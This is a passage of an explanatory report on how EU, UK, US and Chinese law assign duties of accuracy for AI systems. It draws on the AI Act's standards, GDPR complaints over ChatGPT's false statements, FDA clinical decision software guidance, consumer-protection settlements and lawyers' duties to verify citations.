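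Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment tool before December 2027, it can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 text set a final compliance deadline of August 2030.

Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish their standards for the Act by 31 August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announces the first standard written for the Act, but it covers quality management, not accuracy.

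The accuracy standard's number has changed. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, lists the 2025 draft of prEN 18229-2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness". By July 2026, a Luxembourg government overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and included no general accuracy standard among the major drafts. One entry in *AI trustworthiness framework* by DIN, Germany's standards body, still shows the old title above a description of the transparency standard.

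Accuracy now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-4, and DIN gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026. The Commission's request for standards expires less than seven months later, on 28 February 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the new draft as "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to set a limit on how many melanomas a detector may miss. More specialised standards are in preparation, including one on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision. The high-risk rules now have fixed starting dates, so providers may have to comply before an accuracy standard is ready.

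### Whether providers set their own bar

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that a uniform accuracy threshold can't work because the Act covers such different uses. The melanoma table supports this conclusion, since a legal minimum of 95% accuracy would allow the program that always answers "no" and ban Detector Y, which finds the most cancers.

This is a good argument against setting one number for every system, but a regulator could still set separate numbers for separate uses. For example, it could require melanoma detectors to find at least 90% of cases while flagging no more than 10% of healthy people. The Commission's request allows such levels. However, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to focus on procedure and leave the difficult value judgments to providers, because European standards bodies usually avoid making such judgments.

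The criticism that providers set their own accuracy standards is strongest for systems used in recruitment, education and public benefits. Providers of these systems generally assess their own compliance, so the same company can choose the metric, the test data and the threshold, then declare that its product has passed. Medical devices that count as high-risk need an outside assessment, so someone other than the provider can object to those choices.

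Even when providers assess themselves, they must justify their choice of metrics in the technical documentation. National authorities can reject the justification and impose fines of €15 million, or more for large companies. An authority could hardly accept overall accuracy as the only metric for a melanoma detector. But it might not examine a system until people have been harmed, and it needs enough expertise to find a poor choice of metric in a long technical file. Small and medium-sized companies can also submit simplified documentation, an option that the 2026 amendments extended to somewhat larger firms.

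The Act's flexibility is therefore easier to defend than the lack of outside scrutiny. The public has no general right to see the technical file, and outsiders have had trouble following the work on standards. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

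A public office can write its own accuracy requirements into a tender without waiting for a standard or an authority's decision. It can specify the metrics, the groups of people the test must cover, the minimum score for each kind of error, and whether the lower end of the plausible range for that score has to meet the minimum. If the office sets these requirements before it sees any vendor's results, vendors can't choose the measure that makes their product look best.

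## Accuracy duties in data protection, medical, consumer and professional law

A tender protects only the office that issues it. People outside the contract, such as patients or those a chatbot makes false statements about, depend on other laws, most of which predate language models. Depending on the law, the duty of accuracy falls on the organisation that handles personal data, the maker of a medical device, the company that advertises a product or answers a customer, or the lawyer who signs a court filing.

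### Personal data and the complaints against ChatGPT

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data (information about identifiable people), to keep that data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, considering the purposes for which they use it. The United Kingdom has kept this wording. *Generative AI third call for evidence*, a consultation by the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes it in full.

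The rule describes a result in its first half and an effort in its second. The dispute over chatbots is largely about whether effort is enough when a company knows its product will keep producing some false statements about real people.

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to the complaint, Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date, and the company told him this was impossible. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research".

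A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it gave the correct home town and the correct number and gender of his children, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports. The correct details would have made the invented ones more believable to anyone who knew him.

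OpenAI warns users that output may not always be accurate. In the Norwegian complaint, noyb (2025) treats this warning as an admission that the company can't comply with Article 5(1)(d). That argument goes too far if the law requires only reasonable steps, because it would make any honest statement about errors proof of a breach. noyb argues more convincingly that a general warning doesn't correct a particular falsehood, since a reader who knows that chatbots make mistakes still can't tell that the man in the complaint killed nobody.

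European regulators have taken a similar view of warnings. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. The taskforce said in its interim report that OpenAI's transparency measures help users avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The report was not a ruling against OpenAI, and the EDPB (2024) relied partly on public information because the national investigations were confidential.

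No regulator has yet ruled on the Norwegian complaint. The Irish Data Protection Commission took it over because OpenAI's European base is in Dublin, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it.

An earlier complaint about access to data ended without a ruling. A person in the Netherlands had asked which of their data OpenAI held and had used for training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. The company could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but couldn't find every passage that mentioned the person. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The complainant was still dissatisfied but didn't reply to the regulator's last letter, so the regulator treated the complaint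 as resolved, 19 months after it began. A company that can't find everything about someone in its training data also can't correct it all at the source, though it may be able to filter the output.

The most prominent penalty against OpenAI in Europe wouldn't have settled the question either. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €15 million in November 2024. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) lists violations concerning matters such as a data breach, the legal basis for training and age checks, not false statements about people. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because Ireland had become responsible for OpenAI nine months before the authority's decision. The court didn't examine whether any of the violations had taken place.

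### Accurate data and accurate models

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. Data protection accuracy means that information about a person is right and up to date. Statistical accuracy is how often a system's output matches the correct answer. If a model summarises 10,000 customer complaints and gets 99% of them right, its statistical accuracy is high, but 100 customers may have false information in their files.

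The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says the law doesn't require generative AI to be 100% statistically accurate, and that the accuracy needed depends on the model's purpose. A model that helps game designers with storylines can invent facts, even about real people, whereas one that summarises customer complaints has to be accurate both statistically and in the data protection sense. The ICO expects developers to tell the organisations that use their models how accurate they are, and to prevent uses that need greater accuracy, for instance through contracts. Those organisations must then pass this information on to the public and monitor how people use the product.

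A weakness of this approach is that the developer chooses the purpose. The EDPB's taskforce faced the same problem. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* says the taskforce did not regard accurate information as the purpose of ChatGPT's data processing, but worried that users would take made-up output as fact. A purpose stated only in the terms of use shouldn't count for much when millions of people use the product for something else. The ICO partly addresses this by asking developers to research whether people use their systems as intended.

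Respondents to the consultation disagreed about who is mainly responsible for a model's accuracy. AI developers said it was the organisations and consumers who use the model, because they decide what to use it for. A respondent from the financial sector said that developers remain primarily accountable for the quality of the output. One law firm warned that developers might spend less on making their models accurate if disclaimers were enough.

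The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* left the regulator's position largely unchanged. The ICO accepted that developers can't always check whether training data is true and that accurate data won't stop hallucinations, but said accurate data can limit these errors. It also reported receiving little evidence on whether the technical safeguards it had suggested work. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025, so the details may change.

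### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device against its intended use, the purpose its manufacturer claims for it. The manufacturer of a high-risk device must show that it is safe and effective for that use. For most other devices that need clearance, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is as safe and effective as a comparable one already on the market. The FDA sets no general accuracy threshold. A skin cancer detector for dermatologists and one for home use may need different evidence, even if they run the same software.

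Some software that advises clinicians isn't legally a device at all. Under a 2016 law, it falls outside the device rules if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in guidance issued on 29 January 2026:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
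3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the fourth criterion, the law relies on the doctor to catch errors if the doctor can see which facts and guidelines support a recommendation, and so can reject a bad one. Otherwise, an error may pass straight to the patient, so the manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA before selling the product.

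To meet the criterion, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer explain in plain language who should use the software, what information it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also point out what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result. Besides warning the user, disclosing uncertainty can help keep a product outside the device rules.

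Disclosure doesn't help when users have no time to read it, and the FDA says that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can in practice escape device regulation. If the same software predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device. By this reasoning, the device rules should also cover sepsis warning software such as the Epic Sepsis Model.

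The FDA's explanation is automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure, citing a 2004 conference paper. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the previous version (2022) had excluded urgent decisions under the third criterion, so the practical result is the same. The agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) likewise describes the changes as incremental.

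The larger problem is that clinicians who can review a recommendation may still miss its errors. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did markedly worse with flawed advice, although they were free to ignore it. The fourth criterion depends on what the manufacturer intends and what information it provides, not on the share of wrong recommendations that doctors reject. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases".

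Language models also make it harder to identify the "basis" of a recommendation, because a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A doctor can still check a recommendation if the software shows the relevant facts from the patient's record next to the guideline that applies. The guidance gives little help in identifying the basis, since it mentions AI only as one of several methods a manufacturer might describe.

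This exemption does not cover software that gives medical recommendations to patients. Such software counts as a device, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

### Advertised accuracy and wrong answers to customers

Consumer protection law sets no minimum accuracy, but it holds companies to the accuracy they claim. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General said its investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate" (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

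Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors, by the rule of three. At five minutes each, the checks would take experts 25,000 hours. The claim also depends on what the company counted as severe. Three of the 100 GPT-4 emergency summaries had potentially serious errors. That result came from a different model and scale, but the advertised rate would have been remarkably low by comparison.

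The settlement didn't require Pieces to reach any particular rate. The company must clearly explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the product. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Nobody outside the investigation therefore knows the true rate.

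Workado advertised its software as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%, according to National Law Review's *Workado Settles FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations AI Accuracy*. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted its model to work well only on academic texts. Customers used it on other kinds of writing, so good results on academic texts would have been little guide to how well it worked for them.

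The FTC later approved a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. The order would still allow it to sell a detector that is right 53% of the time, as long as its advertising doesn't mislead anyone about that.

No law discussed here requires vendors to eliminate errors, but under this approach a vendor that advertises zero errors needs evidence. Testing on a sample can't confirm an error rate of zero, so the vendor can defend the claim only for something a program can guarantee.

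A company can also be liable for a wrong answer even if it hasn't advertised an accuracy figure. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered what the airline's chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website correctly said that the airline didn't grant such refunds after travel.

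Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement and someone who reasonably relied on it. A clear warning beside the chatbot's answer might have made relying on it less reasonable, but the tribunal didn't have to decide that. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the case is still a good guide to what a customer can expect, because the airline had the correct rule on its website and could have checked the chatbot against it.

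### Lawyers' duty to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check their court filings long before AI tools began introducing errors into them. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing in a federal trial court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, to the best of their knowledge, the law supports their arguments. A lawyer who made a reasonable inquiry can therefore be wrong without breaking the rule.

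The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' general duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may need to check less if experience with a tool gives good reason to rely on it. Relying on experience makes sense for a tool that suggests ideas but is risky for citations, since 50 uses without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 6%.

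In *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025 together with a second case, the High Court of England and Wales held that lawyers must check legal research done with AI against authoritative sources, whether they used AI themselves or relied on someone who did. It compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee. In the second case, 18 of 45 cited authorities didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

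In *Dec v. Mullin*, the case of the copied citations, a US appeals court also focused on the lawyers rather than the tool. The National Law Review quotes its concern about "trained lawyers failing to check the accuracy of legal citations and quotations". The court didn't create a formal duty to check the other side's work.

A lawyer who warns the court that a brief may contain AI errors must still check it. Being candid about errors afterwards can reduce the penalty, as the lawyer's apology did in *Dec*.

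### China's change from accurate content to better accuracy

China considered a much stricter duty in April 2023, when its internet regulator published draft rules requiring content from generative AI to be true and accurate, and requiring providers to take measures to prevent false information. Under a literal reading, a single wrong date in a chatbot's answer would have broken the rule.

The final rules, in force since August 2023, instead require providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable. The draft also required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, whereas the final rules require effective measures to improve the data. The EU similarly softened its requirement for error-free data sets. Both now require effort, which a regulator can assess, and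 no longer demand a result that nobody could guarantee.

### Where reasonable care comes close to zero errors

| Law | Who bears the duty | What counts as a breach | Whether disclosing uncertainty helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy principle | The controller | Leaving personal data inaccurate without taking every reasonable step | Somewhat, but the EDPB's taskforce considers it insufficient |
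| US medical device law | The manufacturer | Selling a device without the clearance or evidence its intended use requires | It can help keep some software outside the rules, but not software for images or urgent decisions |
| US consumer protection law | The company making a claim | A claim that misleads or lacks evidence | Yes, if it makes the claim truthful and clear |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The company giving the answer | A careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies | Possibly, but a correct page elsewhere didn't help Air Canada |
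| Lawyers' professional rules | The lawyer who signs | Failing to make a reasonable check | No, though candour can reduce the penalty |
| China's final rules | The provider | Failing to take effective measures to improve accuracy | Not by itself, because providers must also improve accuracy |

Apart from the first half of the GDPR rule, these laws require care, evidence or an honest claim, rather than a system that is never wrong. The same standard can still be very demanding when checking is easy. A lawyer can look up a case in two minutes, so there is hardly ever a good excuse for citing one that doesn't exist, and courts treat an invented citation almost as if the law required zero errors. A lawyer who misjudges how a real precedent applies to a new case has much more leeway, because even a careful reader can get that wrong.

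The duty should therefore become stricter as checking gets easier. If software that compares a brief with a database of judgments costs a few dollars, it is hard to call a lawyer's inquiry reasonable without it. It is similarly hard to call an airline's care reasonable if it didn't check its chatbot's answers against a handful of published fare rules.

### Whether duties on users excuse developers

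When a court fines a lawyer over cases a chatbot invented, the company that sold the chatbot usually pays nothing. Critics can fairly object that the law lets developers profit from a product while its users answer for the errors. This arrangement also wastes time. Suppose 2,000 law firms each spend 100 hours a year checking one product's citations, and the vendor could halve that time by showing each case beside its citation. The feature would save the firms 100,000 hours a year, but because the duty to verify falls on them, it gives the vendor no legal reason to build it.

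In principle, though, one party's duty doesn't cancel another's. A hospital's duty to its patients didn't stop Texas from investigating Pieces, and a lawyer's failure to check a brief wouldn't excuse false advertising by a legal research company. The FDA's fourth criterion links the two duties, since the manufacturer faces fewer rules only if it gives the clinician the means to check. It is sensible to require users to check only when they have those means. The duty is fair for lawyers with access to a legal database, but not for a nurse who has seconds to respond to an alert.

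The objection is strongest for general-purpose chatbots. Duties under device law depend on the use a developer intends, and those under consumer law depend on the claims it makes. The EU AI Act also classifies systems by intended purpose. A developer that promises little and names no particular use can therefore avoid most of these duties, even if doctors, lawyers and caseworkers use its product every day. Regulators can examine how a company actually markets a product, but vague advertising gives them little evidence.

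Data protection law is the main exception, because it also protects people who never used the product. If a stranger had asked ChatGPT about Holmen and believed the answer, Holmen could not have protected himself by being careful. Requiring users to verify answers would have helped only if the stranger had complied. The developer is often the only party that can act in time to address such errors, yet enforcement has been slowest against developers. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.
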